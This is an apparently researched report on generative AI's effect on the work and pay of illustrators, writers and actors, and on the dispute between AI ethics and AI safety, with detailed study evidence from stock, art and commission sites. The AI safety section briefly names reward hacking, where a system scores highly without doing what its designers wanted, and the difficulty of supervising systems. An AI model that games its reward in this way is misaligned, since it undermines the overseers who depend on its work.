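# Generative AI's harm to creative workers, and the dispute between those who put present harms first and those who put future catastrophe first

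## How creative workers earn, and who argues about AI harm

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing work. Since 2022 companies have sold it to publishers, advertisers, studios and game makers that hire illustrators, writers, translators and actors, usually at a small fraction of what a person charges. Many of these workers report losing jobs to it. When they began to complain, people who study the dangers of AI were already arguing about which dangers should come first. Some give priority to present harm, meaning the damage that systems already in use do to identifiable people, while others give priority to catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI will cause deaths or a loss of human control on a very large scale.

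The dispute raises two questions. How much paid work and income have creative workers lost because of generative AI? And does giving attention, money or law-making to the risk of a future catastrophe leave less for these workers? Both questions are easier to judge if we know how creative workers made a living before the software arrived. Most earned little, and their income came from several kinds of payment at once.

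### Fees, royalties and day rates

Creative workers are people who earn money by writing, drawing, designing, photographing, translating, acting or lending their voices. Some are salaried employees, such as the graphic designers, video editors, animators and art directors who work for advertising agencies, game studios and marketing departments. In *The Future of Creative Work* (2026), the software company Adobe counted about 11,300 American postings for creative professionals in a sample of job advertisements from April 2026.

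Many others are freelancers. *UK Audiovisual Performers* (Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) cites a parliamentary figure of 49% for British creative workers, and notes that official income statistics miss self-employed earnings because they rely on payroll records. A freelance illustrator who loses work to software hears from a client less often, rather than getting a dismissal letter as an employee would.

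Illustrators typically work on commission. A client describes a book cover or magazine picture, agrees a fee and receives the image, often with limits on its use. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, surveyed 1,451 British visual artists for its *New Report* (2024). The median artist who works mainly at art earns £12,500 a year from self-employment, about half of a full-time minimum wage. Many also have other jobs, 46% of which are outside creative fields. Median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Image generators were on sale for little more than the last year of that period, so most of the decline probably has other causes. *New Report* cites the pandemic and Brexit.

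Photographers and illustrators can also sell the same picture many times through a stock agency, an online catalogue from which customers license ready-made images. Adobe pays contributors 33% of the net price of a photo or illustration, according to its *Royalty rates for content*, updated in July 2026. On a plan that costs $29.99 a month for ten photos, this comes to $0.99 a photo. For the largest subscriptions, the guaranteed minimum starts at $0.33, and a thousand sales at that rate bring in $330. Stock pictures are deliberately generic, so a customer who needs a picture of a handshake or a bowl of salad has little reason to care who made it.

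Publishers usually pay novelists an advance before a book comes out. The author receives nothing more until royalties, a percentage of sales, have covered the advance. A survey of 5,699 American authors by the Authors Guild (2023), their main professional organisation, put the median income of full-time authors from their books at $10,000 in 2022. With income from editing, teaching, speaking, copywriting, journalism and similar work included, the median was $20,000. Full-time romance writers had a median of $31,725 from books, and literary novelists $5,000. In Britain, CREATe's 2022 survey found a median of £7,000 from self-employed writing among people who spent at least half their working time on it. That was 38.2% less in real terms than in 2018, a fall that came before ChatGPT existed.

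The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* reports on a 2025 survey that included 258 published novelists. In it, the researcher Clementine Collett explains that most authors cannot live on novels alone and rely on other income, such as freelance copywriting or translation. Some people make a whole career of this work, which is paid by the word, the hour or the project, while novelists use the income to support themselves as they write. Software that can write acceptable product descriptions may therefore be enough to end a novelist's career, even if it cannot write a good novel.

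Screen actors in the United States work largely under contracts between their union, SAG-AFTRA, and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. Since July 2026, the minimum for an actor hired for a role has been $1,283 a day, or $4,456 a week for one hired by the week, according to AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). A background actor, who fills out a crowd or a restaurant, gets $231 a day. Small films pay less, with a daily minimum of $257 for those in the ultra-low-budget class (SAGindie, 2026). These daily rates are good, but it is difficult to get enough days of work.

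Residuals help to fill gaps in performers' income. SAG-AFTRA's *What is a residual?* defines a residual as additional pay that a performer receives when a production is used beyond what the first fee covered, for instance when a cinema film appears on television or a network repeats an episode. Only principal performers whose image or voice remains in the released version qualify, so background actors receive just the day rate. In Britain, Ehlinger and colleagues found that, among those who mainly perform for a living and answered the question, about two-thirds had received royalties or residuals from television abroad, but only a quarter had received them from subscription streaming. Nearly all respondents (96%) thought that buy-outs were becoming more common. A buy-out is a single fee that covers all later uses, so the actor earns nothing more from the recording.

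The median British performer in that group earned £17,500 from performing in the 2022/23 tax year, and £22,500 including other work. Scripted film and television were the most important sources of income, followed by theatre and audio-only recordings. Some performers also mentioned corporate role play, in which actors simulate difficult customers or colleagues at training workshops. Commercials, audiobooks and jobs of this kind can support a stage career financially, much as copywriting can support a novelist.

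### What the generators do, and when they arrived

Image generators turn a typed description into a picture. Text generators produce articles, translations, scripts or slogans from a written request. Voice generators read text aloud in an invented voice or a copy of a particular person's voice. A short recording of the person is often enough to make the copy. Video generators turn a description or a still picture into moving images, and the newer ones add speech and sound.

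Generative AI systems all learn from existing works. A developer collects enormous numbers of texts, pictures or recordings and runs them through a program that gradually adjusts its internal settings to get better at a simple task. For text, the task is to predict the next word; for images, it is commonly to recover a picture from visual noise with the help of a caption. The trained program can produce new material in the style of the works it learned from, including the style of a named illustrator if the collection held enough of that person's work. It can also reproduce parts of those works. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) notes that the training set for the image generator Stable Diffusion included pictures from Pinterest and from the art marketplace Fine Art America. Most of the artists did not know their work was being used this way, and lawsuits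 followed.

No single date marks when such output became good enough to sell, because buyers differ in what they will accept. Images came first. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all reached the public during 2022, and their pictures were soon good enough for a blog post or a cheap book cover, though hands and lettering often came out wrong. Text followed within months, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Katell and colleagues call its release a watershed in public awareness, but add that software for making convincing content had existed for some time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, produced much better writing. Voice cloning became a cheap consumer product in early 2023 with the start-up ElevenLabs. Video took longest. OpenAI demonstrated Sora in February 2024 and put it on sale that December, and in May 2025 Google's Veo 3 could produce short clips with matching dialogue.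 Marketplaces adapted quickly. Adobe's stock catalogue accepts AI-generated images, and the freelance site Fiverr lets sellers offer AI-enhanced art, so human and machine-made work now often appear on the same page of search results.

By late 2026 one person with a few subscriptions can get a polished illustration in under a minute, narration in a cloned voice, short film scenes with dialogue and a novel-length manuscript. Products such as Squibler and Qyx AI Book Creator, both named by the University of Cambridge in November 2025, draft entire books. In an April 2026 survey by Adobe, which sells generative AI tools, 57.6% of American photo professionals reported substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting objects from backgrounds, and half used it to combine several images into one. Only 8.1% used it in setting up cameras and lights. Some respondents said they made fewer social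 media posts because clients now generate their own. An art director said her team may use AI for mock-ups, but her employer bans AI-generated people from finished advertisements, so these still use models and actors even though the software could replace them.

### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community that works mainly on present harms, such as biased hiring or credit software, poor treatment of workers and the use of people's data without consent, and on who answers for the damage. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its members usually see a harmful system as a symptom of the institutions that built and bought it, and their remedies include regulation and giving the people affected a say. They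 work in universities, advocacy groups, some company teams and independent centres such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Public research funds are also important to the field. For example, Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council supported the study by Katell and colleagues, for which several unions helped to bring creative workers together.

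AI safety is the community that works mainly on keeping capable AI systems under control and preventing catastrophe. The most extreme form of catastrophic risk is existential risk, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Roytburg and Miller name Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the community's founding thinkers, and say a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned their worries into a technical programme. One of the paper's five problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another is how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Safety researchers work at universities, government institutes, non-profit laboratories and AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some are therefore paid by companies whose products compete with artists. For *What holds AI safety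 together*, a provisional study, social science doctoral students mapped the co-authors of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. They found universities at the centre of the network and the leading companies surprisingly insular. Americans contributed to 58% of the most-cited articles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*. Much of the field's money comes from the AI companies themselves and from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation does the most good. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

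The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are both slightly misleading. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, written after the open letters of 2023 had made the dispute public, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, and that biased police software is a safety issue for the person it affects. They think the deepest disagreement is about whether anyone will be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control. People in AI safety generally expect that someone eventually will, while people in AI ethics generally consider the possibility negligible or nonexistent in the foreseeable future. The two groups agree on much else, including the need for regulation and a distrust of technology companies' promises.

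Many researchers cannot be assigned to either camp. Roytburg and Miller classified 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their use of terms typical of safety or of ethics, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. But among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists, though a single term from the other list was enough to count an author as mixed. The study's percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every collaboration that involves a mixed author. The 83.1% would then cover only collaborations between authors who each used terms from just one list.

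Other people belong to neither community. An illustrator who has never read a paper from either field may believe both that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do and that those systems have taken half her clients. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, are also outside both communities. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), a book chapter, treats them as the natural opponents of both. It argues that the supposed contest between ethics and safety for a fixed pool of attention and resources rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that the two would do better to work together.

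## What displacement means and how it is measured

Displacement is the loss of paid work that a person would have had without generative AI. Measuring it for an illustrator, for example, requires comparing the commissions she received in 2025 with the number she would have received that year without image generators. The second number can't be observed, so every figure for displacement depends on an estimate.

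Comparing incomes with those of earlier years gives a bad estimate of displacement, because incomes also fall for other reasons, as the long decline among British visual artists shows. Displacement can also occur while incomes rise. Suppose an illustrator's commissions rise from ten a month to twelve, but a booming advertising market would have brought her fifteen without generative AI. She earns more than before, but she has lost three commissions a month to the software.

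### Exposure, crowd-out and lower pay

Warnings about the number of jobs at risk usually rely on exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. Many studies take their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The team, mostly from OpenAI, started with the US Department of Labor's descriptions of what people in each occupation do. Human raters and GPT-4 then judged whether access to a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. By this measure, about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected.

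Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt the software. Halving the time a task takes does not necessarily eliminate a job. A copywriter who finishes a brochure in half the time might lose half her hours, write twice as many brochures or finish work early.

The scores are also less reliable than their wide use suggests. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the exercise with three newer AI models as raters, which produced average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. It also describes a comparison of a decade's exposure indices, which correlated only weakly with one another, and none of which was good on its own at predicting who would become unemployed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 scores and Anthropic's measure of observed AI use across 756 occupations, which leaves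 more than half of the variation in use unexplained.

Two jobs with the same score can fare differently, depending on which tasks the software can do. In King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey report that job postings fell by 6.1% on average in highly exposed occupations across 39 countries. But according to Lund and colleagues, the two researchers found that automation predicted job loss and stagnant wages only where it lowered the expertise a job requires. For example, an employer still needs a designer if software resizes the designer's pictures, but if software devises the pictures, almost anyone in the office can resize them.

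Crowd-out is a fall in human output or sales caused by AI-made works entering the same market. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found crowd-out on the Japanese art site Pixiv, where illustrators uploaded fewer pictures after a prominent image generator launched. Much of the work on such sites is unpaid, so crowd-out can happen without anyone losing a job. A worker can also be displaced without this kind of crowd-out, for example when an advertising agency stops hiring a freelancer and generates its storyboards itself.

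Generative AI can make a job worse without eliminating it. A narrator who records the same audiobook for less money has taken a pay cut. An animator who keeps her salary but now spends her mornings correcting generated frames has had her tasks changed, which she may hate. In practice, these changes and job losses occur together. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional artists, most of whom strongly opposed using generative AI. The artists reported pressure to use it from clients, bosses and peers, added stress, and fewer job opportunities. Only the reduction in job opportunities is displacement, and a worker's own account of it still includes a guess about what would have happened without AI.

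### Three hard cases

If a magazine that used to pay an illustrator $600 for a picture now generates the picture and pays her $300 to fix the hands and lettering, the loss of the original commission is displacement. The repair job is new work that makes up part of the loss. If it takes her as long as the drawing did, she is $300 worse off. If it takes half as long and she can fill the spare hours at her old rate, she loses no income, but she still loses the kind of work she trained for. A survey that asks whether she still works as an illustrator will miss the change in both cases.

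The answer depends on the details of the story. If the magazine still wants an original drawing, but offers $300 because it could use a generator instead, she has the same job at half the pay. If the client is a small blog that would never have paid $600, the repair job exists only because of the generator, which has added $300 to her income.

The second case is a novelist who earns $8,000 a year from books and $12,000 from copywriting. Her copywriting clients switch to ChatGPT and she loses most of the $12,000, while her income from books stays the same. She has been displaced as a copywriter, but someone studying novelists would record no loss, because her next book still comes out on schedule. Her novels may be affected only later, if she can no longer afford to write them.

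The third case is an artist who stops posting pictures online in protest. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt introduced an image generator and made members' pictures available for training by default. Lin found in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists then published 21% fewer works, relative to makers of craft objects. An artist who withdraws has usually lost no paid work directly, since nobody paid her to post. But she may lose commissions from people who would have found her through the site. Taken literally, the definition of displacement includes those commissions, because she would have had them in a world without AI.

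The term "displacement" is more useful if it excludes those commissions and covers only work that clients or employers stop offering. The protester's loss is real, but it has a different remedy. A credible promise not to train on her pictures might bring her back to the site, but it would not help an illustrator whose client has already cancelled.

### Difference-in-differences

To estimate how much work creative workers would have had without AI, economists often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected group. Suppose the average illustrator had ten commissions a month before image generators arrived and has seven now. Over the same period, the average potter, whose work image generators can't do, went from ten orders a month to nine because customers had less money. If illustrators would also have fallen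 to nine without AI, then AI accounts for two of the three lost commissions, while a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all three to it.

This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They test it by checking whether the groups moved together before AI arrived. A good match in earlier years makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it, because two groups can move together for a long time and then diverge for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a strike.

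The choice of comparison group can also distort the result. Photographers may be a worse comparison for illustrators than potters are, even though they resemble illustrators more closely, because they also lose work to image generators. In the invented figures below, every group loses one commission a month to weak demand, while illustrators lose two more to AI and photographers lose one more.

| Group | Before | After | Change | Estimated loss to illustrators, using this comparison |
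|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | 10 | 7 | −3 | |
| Potters | 10 | 9 | −1 | 2 |
| Photographers | 10 | 8 | −2 | 1 |

With photographers as the comparison group, the study measures half of illustrators' true loss. If photographers had also lost two commissions to AI, the study would show no loss, and a newspaper might report that AI has had no effect on illustrators.

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares the output of researchers who write with generative AI with that of researchers who do not. Some people in the second group had co-authors in the first, and probably benefited from the software indirectly. When the study excluded them, the estimated effect of AI grew.

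Researchers who count workers can also make the opposite error and overstate displacement. If there are 100 illustrators and 100 potters, and ten illustrators become potters, there are then 90 illustrators and 110 potters. Comparing the two groups gives a gap of 20, although only ten people have left illustration.

### American artists in national data

The most direct national evidence comes from *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis 2025), published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. Christos Makridis, of Arizona State University, used two official sources covering 2017 to 2024. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) cover jobs and wages reported by employers, while the American Community Survey (ACS) is a survey of households and so includes self-employed people.

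Makridis compared artistic occupations by their exposure to language models, as scored by Eloundou and colleagues. Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* gives scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, about 0.50 for art directors, 0.18 for actors, and 0.04 for dancers. If language models were driving down artists' pay, composers and animators should have fallen behind actors and dancers in pay after 2022.

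The estimated effects on earnings were close to zero through 2023, and slightly positive in some versions of the calculation. The household survey showed a modest rise in earnings for the more exposed artists in 2023, which partly faded in 2024. Jobs in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in only some versions of the calculation. The clearest change was in hours, which rose in the exposed occupations from 2022 and stayed high through 2024.

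Makridis thinks AI is changing artists' tasks more than it is taking their work. In a Gallup panel of employees, about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. The artists used it especially for finding and trying out ideas. The panel is good evidence of what employed artists do with AI, but much weaker evidence about displacement, because it does not capture clients who generate a poster instead of hiring an illustrator.

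The rise in hours is not entirely reassuring either, because artists who work longer for the same annual income earn less per hour. AI is unlikely to explain why hours began rising in 2022, when the main generators were only just reaching the public.

The comparison could also understate or overstate AI's effect. The scores measure what language models could do as of early 2023, so actors count as lightly exposed, although a cloned voice can replace some of them in an audiobook or a commercial. To the extent that this has already happened, actors' losses, like those of the photographers in the table, make losses in other occupations look smaller. Live performers also lost much of their work in the pandemic and then got some of it back. Their recovery could make employment in composing or animation look weak by contrast, even if AI had no effect on it.

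Average earnings can rise because low earners have left. If three illustrators earn $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the average is $20,000. When the first gives up and becomes a teacher, the average among those who remain is $25,000. Makridis does not rely on earnings alone. In an article for the Association for Cultural Economics International, he cautions against taking the results to mean there is no risk of displacement. He expects harm to appear in hiring, contracts and bargaining before it appears in pay. In an interview for the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT*, he called the findings "somewhat positive" and noted their large statistical uncertainty.

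The study gives good reason to doubt that artists' pay collapsed nationwide in the first year or two. It is weaker evidence about the period since, because its data end in 2024, when video generators had only just gone on sale.

### Job advertisements and payrolls

More recently, Adobe found that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, and that the share listing AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. Adobe interprets this as creative work being redistributed rather than creative workers being replaced, but it sells AI tools and so has an interest in that conclusion.

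The 8% is weak evidence for that. The September figure came from about 28,000 postings on Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, which forced Adobe to find another source, so the April figure came from about 25,000 postings supplied by the data company Revelio Labs. The increase may be real, or it may come from the change of source or from seasonal differences in hiring between September and April. Adobe acknowledges that postings are not hires and that six months is too short to establish a trend. Advertisements for staff also leave out the commissions that freelancers live on.

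In the same study, Adobe estimates that 12 million Americans are training for creative work, and 77% of those it surveyed consider generative AI very or extremely important to their future creative careers. If one of them uses it to win a contract that would otherwise have gone to an experienced designer, the designer has lost work because of AI, even though another person got the job and the number of postings stayed the same.

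Payroll records, by contrast, show job losses. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026), by economists and statisticians at the US Copyright Office, covers film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, employment fell by 6.0% on average in these industries and rose by 3.9% in all the others. The paper's difference-in-differences calculation gives a loss of 1,432 workers for the average combination of state and industry.

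That is a large effect, but the calculation is fragile. It uses numbers of workers instead of percentages, so 4% growth adds 4,000 people to a comparison industry of 100,000 but only 400 to one of 10,000. The data narrowly passed the test for parallel trends. A difference in earlier trends as large as the one observed would turn up by chance about 9% of the time, and the usual cut-off is 5%. Publishing also includes software companies, whose programmers have separate reasons to worry about AI. Palmedo and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the fall, and they cite the pandemic and the 2023 strikes as complications.

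Much besides generative AI was affecting employment in Hollywood. Streaming companies had spent heavily to attract subscribers, and Milken Institute's *A Hollywood Reset* (2025) reports that streaming revenue grew by 150% between 2019 and 2023. That growth did not make up for shrinking income from cinemas, broadcast television and cable, and national entertainment employment fell by 13.8% over the same four years. The report cites a forecast of 30% growth in streaming revenue over the following five years. Writers and actors went on strike in 2023, and by that December Hollywood employment was 26% below its 2022 peak, according to Otis College's *More than 17% of Entertainment Workers Lost Jobs During Strikes* (2023).

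No video generator was yet good enough to cause that drop, but many of the jobs have not come back. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) shows that film and video employment was still lower in February 2026 than ten years earlier. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) reports that California lost 29.6% of its film, television and sound jobs between late 2022 and 2025, and concludes that AI is not the reason the state's creative economy is shrinking. The timing supports this conclusion for the first year, but it cannot show whether AI has since become one of the reasons that studios hire fewer people.

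Interest rates pose a similar problem. The US Federal Reserve raised them steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as generative AI arrived, and companies often cut advertising and delay hiring when borrowing is expensive. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to economic conditions. Researchers could therefore mistake the effect of higher interest rates for the effect of ChatGPT.

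Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in employment among workers exposed to generative AI is due to monetary policy. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reviews a study by Tucker that found a 12.4% relative fall in employment among exposed workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Another research team found that exposed occupations were no more sensitive to interest rates than others, though its measure was indirect. Meng and Chen add that similar gaps between exposed and other workers appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before generative AI was available.

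### How a national average can miss a real loss

In a hypothetical occupation, members earn $500 million a year in total, $100 million of it from making pictures for websites. If generative AI reduces income from website pictures by 20%, to $80 million, the occupation's total income falls by only 4%, to $480 million. People who make only website pictures would lose 20% of their income if the losses were spread evenly. If the losses were uneven, some could lose all their clients.

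A national study would have trouble detecting any of this. Each estimate has a margin of error, because surveys reach only some people and incomes rise and fall for many reasons. If the study estimates a fall of 4%, with a margin of six percentage points either way, the true change could be anything from a fall of 10% to a rise of 2%. Because that range includes zero, the study would report no statistically significant effect. Economists call this a null result, and it is easy to mistake for proof that nothing happened. If the other $400 million grows by 5%, the total does not fall at all. The study could then correctly report that the occupation's income held steady, even though the picture-makers had lost a fifth of theirs.

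Meng and Chen calculated how much job loss such results leave possible. They used a monthly household survey to recalculate comparisons between more and less exposed occupations across the American economy, including one by the Budget Lab at Yale. In the Budget Lab comparison, employment in the exposed occupations did about 1% better than in the others. But the margin of error runs from about 5% worse to 8% better, so the result is consistent with a relative loss of 4%. A study of artists alone covers far fewer occupations and people, so its margin of error will often be wider.

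Meng and Chen then asked whether a loss within this range would be large, given how little people were using AI. American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours with it between late 2024 and mid-2026. In the data for the Budget Lab comparison, each hour of use saved about 0.36 of an hour. Their benchmark was an extreme case in which employers turn all of the saved time into job cuts. An occupation that does a tenth of its work with AI would then lose about 3.6% of its jobs. The data can't rule out a loss of up to 3.9%, so even if employers had cut jobs for every hour saved, the comparison could still have produced a null result. The gap is wider in a second comparison, modelled on work by the economist Bharat Chandar, where the limit is 4.5% and the benchmark is 3.5%.

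This does not show that the losses occurred, and the best estimate in both comparisons is slightly favourable. The calculation also assumes that every occupation responds to AI in the same way and that exposure scores match the hours people spend using it. Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. The limit is close enough to the benchmark that small changes can alter the conclusion. In one version, the results appeared to rule out the extreme case, but they no longer did when Meng and Chen ran the simulation with many more draws.

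The benchmark has a further weakness for creative workers because it starts from the time people save in their own jobs. A marketing manager who generates a picture in one minute may save no time compared with emailing an illustrator, but the illustrator loses the whole commission.

More data will not fix this if they leave out the workers concerned. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its OEWS survey does not cover the self-employed, and the payroll records that Palmedo and colleagues used leave out independent contractors. According to the National Endowment for the Arts (2025), 33% of American artists were self-employed in 2022, compared with 10% of all workers. NORC's *National Survey of Artists Sheds Light on Invisible Workforce* (2026) reports a higher share from a survey of 2,618 artists that did not rely on job titles. Half were self-employed in their main job, and 30% had a main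 job outside the arts, such as nursing or sales. The median income from the main job was $15,000.

Household surveys such as the American Community Survey (ACS) reach many of these freelancers but can miss their loss of work. An illustrator who goes from ten commissions a month to four still counts as a working illustrator, so the employment figures do not change. Her income and hours might show the loss if she is in the sample. A nurse who used to sell drawings in the evenings is probably recorded only as a nurse.

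Studies of a single marketplace avoid some of these problems because they can follow individual sellers from month to month. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), for instance, found that freelancers in the most affected occupations on a large online platform lost both work and earnings after ChatGPT came out. But such records do not cover work done off the platform. If a copywriter loses three jobs on the platform and finds two elsewhere, the records will show a loss of three jobs, although the net loss is one.

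## Illustrators and other visual artists

Websites where artists show or sell pictures record the date of every upload and order, so they provide some of the best evidence of how image generators affected visual artists. Economists have studied activity on four of these sites around late 2022, when the generators first became popular. Artists posted less on two of the sites, and many human sellers stopped contributing to a third. On the fourth, a Chinese commission site, artists received far more orders at much lower prices. Surveys cover the years since, but the share of artists who report losing income to AI ranges from 12% to 54%, depending on who answered.

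### Fewer uploads and fewer bookmarks

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). Illustrators post there for free and earn money by selling their viewers monthly subscriptions, commissioned pictures or books. In October 2022 the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated.

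The share among new comics was only 4%. NovelAI tended to change details such as a character's clothes from one picture to the next, which ruins a comic but doesn't matter in a single illustration. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences calculation. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Uploads by the two groups had followed similar trends until then. Between the launch and March 2023, illustrators uploaded 10.1% less than the comic artists' trend would predict.

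The fall was steepest, at about 15%, among the most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had posted at least 12 pictures a month. The less prolific half posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that less experienced artists may have used AI for first sketches or details, though they can't confirm this from their data. Under 0.5% of established illustrators openly switched to posting mainly AI images after the launch.

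Commercial illustrators, who link to a shop or paid subscription in most of their posts, uploaded 14.3% less when compared with commercial comic artists, against a drop of 9.4% for other illustrators. But commercial illustrators' uploads rose by about 6% relative to those of other illustrators. Their estimated drop is larger because commercial comic artists raised their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists in the same months. The gap between 14.3% and 9.4% is therefore growth that commercial illustrators missed, and it counts as a loss only if they would otherwise have grown as fast as commercial comic artists.

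Bookmarks are a better guide to income than uploads, because viewers bookmark pictures they like and some later become subscribers. After the launch, each illustration received about 30% fewer bookmarks a month, again relative to comics. The two groups had begun to diverge slightly before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022.

They also compared franchises, such as Pokémon and the video game Genshin Impact, by the number of AI images that arrived relative to the number of illustrations people had been posting. Bookmarks fell most in the franchises where this ratio was highest. This is good evidence of competition, since a general fear of AI would have affected artists in every franchise. Uploads showed the same pattern less clearly, and a link that strong would turn up by chance about 7.5% of the time.

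The illustrators most exposed to AI images began to use fewer of the descriptive tags popular with AI users and to spread their work over more franchises. Someone who had drawn only Pokémon, for example, might start to draw Naruto as well.

### Fewer human sellers in a growing market

Pixiv's records do not include sales. The best source of sales data is a large stock-image platform, which Goldberg and Lam (2025) do not name in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept labelled AI-generated images, except those that contain real brands. Goldberg and Lam compared 1,445 search terms open to AI images, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names where AI images remained banned, such as Starbucks. The platform charges the same for every picture, so sellers could not respond by cutting prices.

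Goldberg and Lam estimated that the number of artists uploading non-AI images fell by about 23%, while total sales rose by 39%. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), presented at Northwestern University, gives revised estimates with larger effects, in which the number of non-AI artists falls by 29% and sales of their images fall by 28%, while total sales rise by 82%.

The number of human sellers and their total sales fell by almost the same proportion, so average sales per remaining human seller barely changed. The loss was concentrated among people who stopped uploading. Some may have given up because their pictures no longer sold. Others may have switched to AI, which would remove them from the count of non-AI artists even though they were still earning.

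Many non-AI artists left the platform before they had much AI-generated work to compete with. In the 2025 estimates, the number of non-AI artists fell by about 16% during the six months the platform took to put its new policy into practice. Some may have left because they expected the market to collapse or because they objected to the policy.

The sales figures are also rough. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not how many times, so they can't say how much income anyone lost. Human sellers may also have moved from the open search terms to the brand names, where they were safe from AI, which would exaggerate the effect. When Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to the brand images that least resembled the open ones, the results were largely the same.

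Fewer human sellers left search terms that mostly return pictures of people than left other search terms. The platform requires a signed release from the person pictured in such images. The revised study also found that human sellers moved into niches, while AI images clustered around similar subjects and styles.

### Protest as well as lost demand

Digital artists published 21% fewer works on DeviantArt after the site introduced its own generator. Many of them also post on Instagram, which did not introduce the generator, so comparing their posts on the two sites can separate protest from lost demand. If clients and viewers had lost interest in digital art, artists should have posted less on both. Lin followed 1,467 artists with professional Instagram accounts and found that the digital artists among them cut their posts by 24% on DeviantArt but by only 6% on Instagram, a change too small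 to distinguish from zero.

Artists had apparently kept drawing but stopped posting their work on DeviantArt, which had offered their pictures for AI training by default. DeviantArt reversed that default after two days, but the artists did not return in the same numbers. Lin reports an even larger reaction on LOFTER, a Chinese art site, where another research team found that artists posted 40% to 50% fewer works after the site added an AI generator. The decline persisted after LOFTER removed the generator.

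Lin also looked for a loss of attention but found no clear change in views or downloads per picture. In slides from January 2025, Lin concludes that anger or fear of future competition explains the fall better. Lost attention can't be ruled out, because the estimate for views is imprecise enough to allow a drop of about a quarter. But the Instagram result is hard to explain without protest, and most of DeviantArt's 21% fall is probably not due to displacement.

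The figure may also be too high for artists in general. Lin studied artists who had stayed active for years and whose work DeviantArt had featured on its daily page. On Pixiv, the most productive artists cut back most and the least productive did not cut back at all, so a sample of established artists will tend to show a larger fall than the whole site.

### More orders at lower prices

A few days after NovelAI's launch, hackers stole its image model and put it online. People in China, who had had little access to foreign generators, could now run it at home for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to study Mihuashi, China's leading site for commissioned art. Clients on the site describe a picture and give a price range, artists offer to draw it, and the client chooses an artist.

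Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. They compared full-body drawings of anime characters, which the leaked model made well, with wallpapers, which they thought the model could not make. They report that after the leak, the average price of a character drawing fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%.

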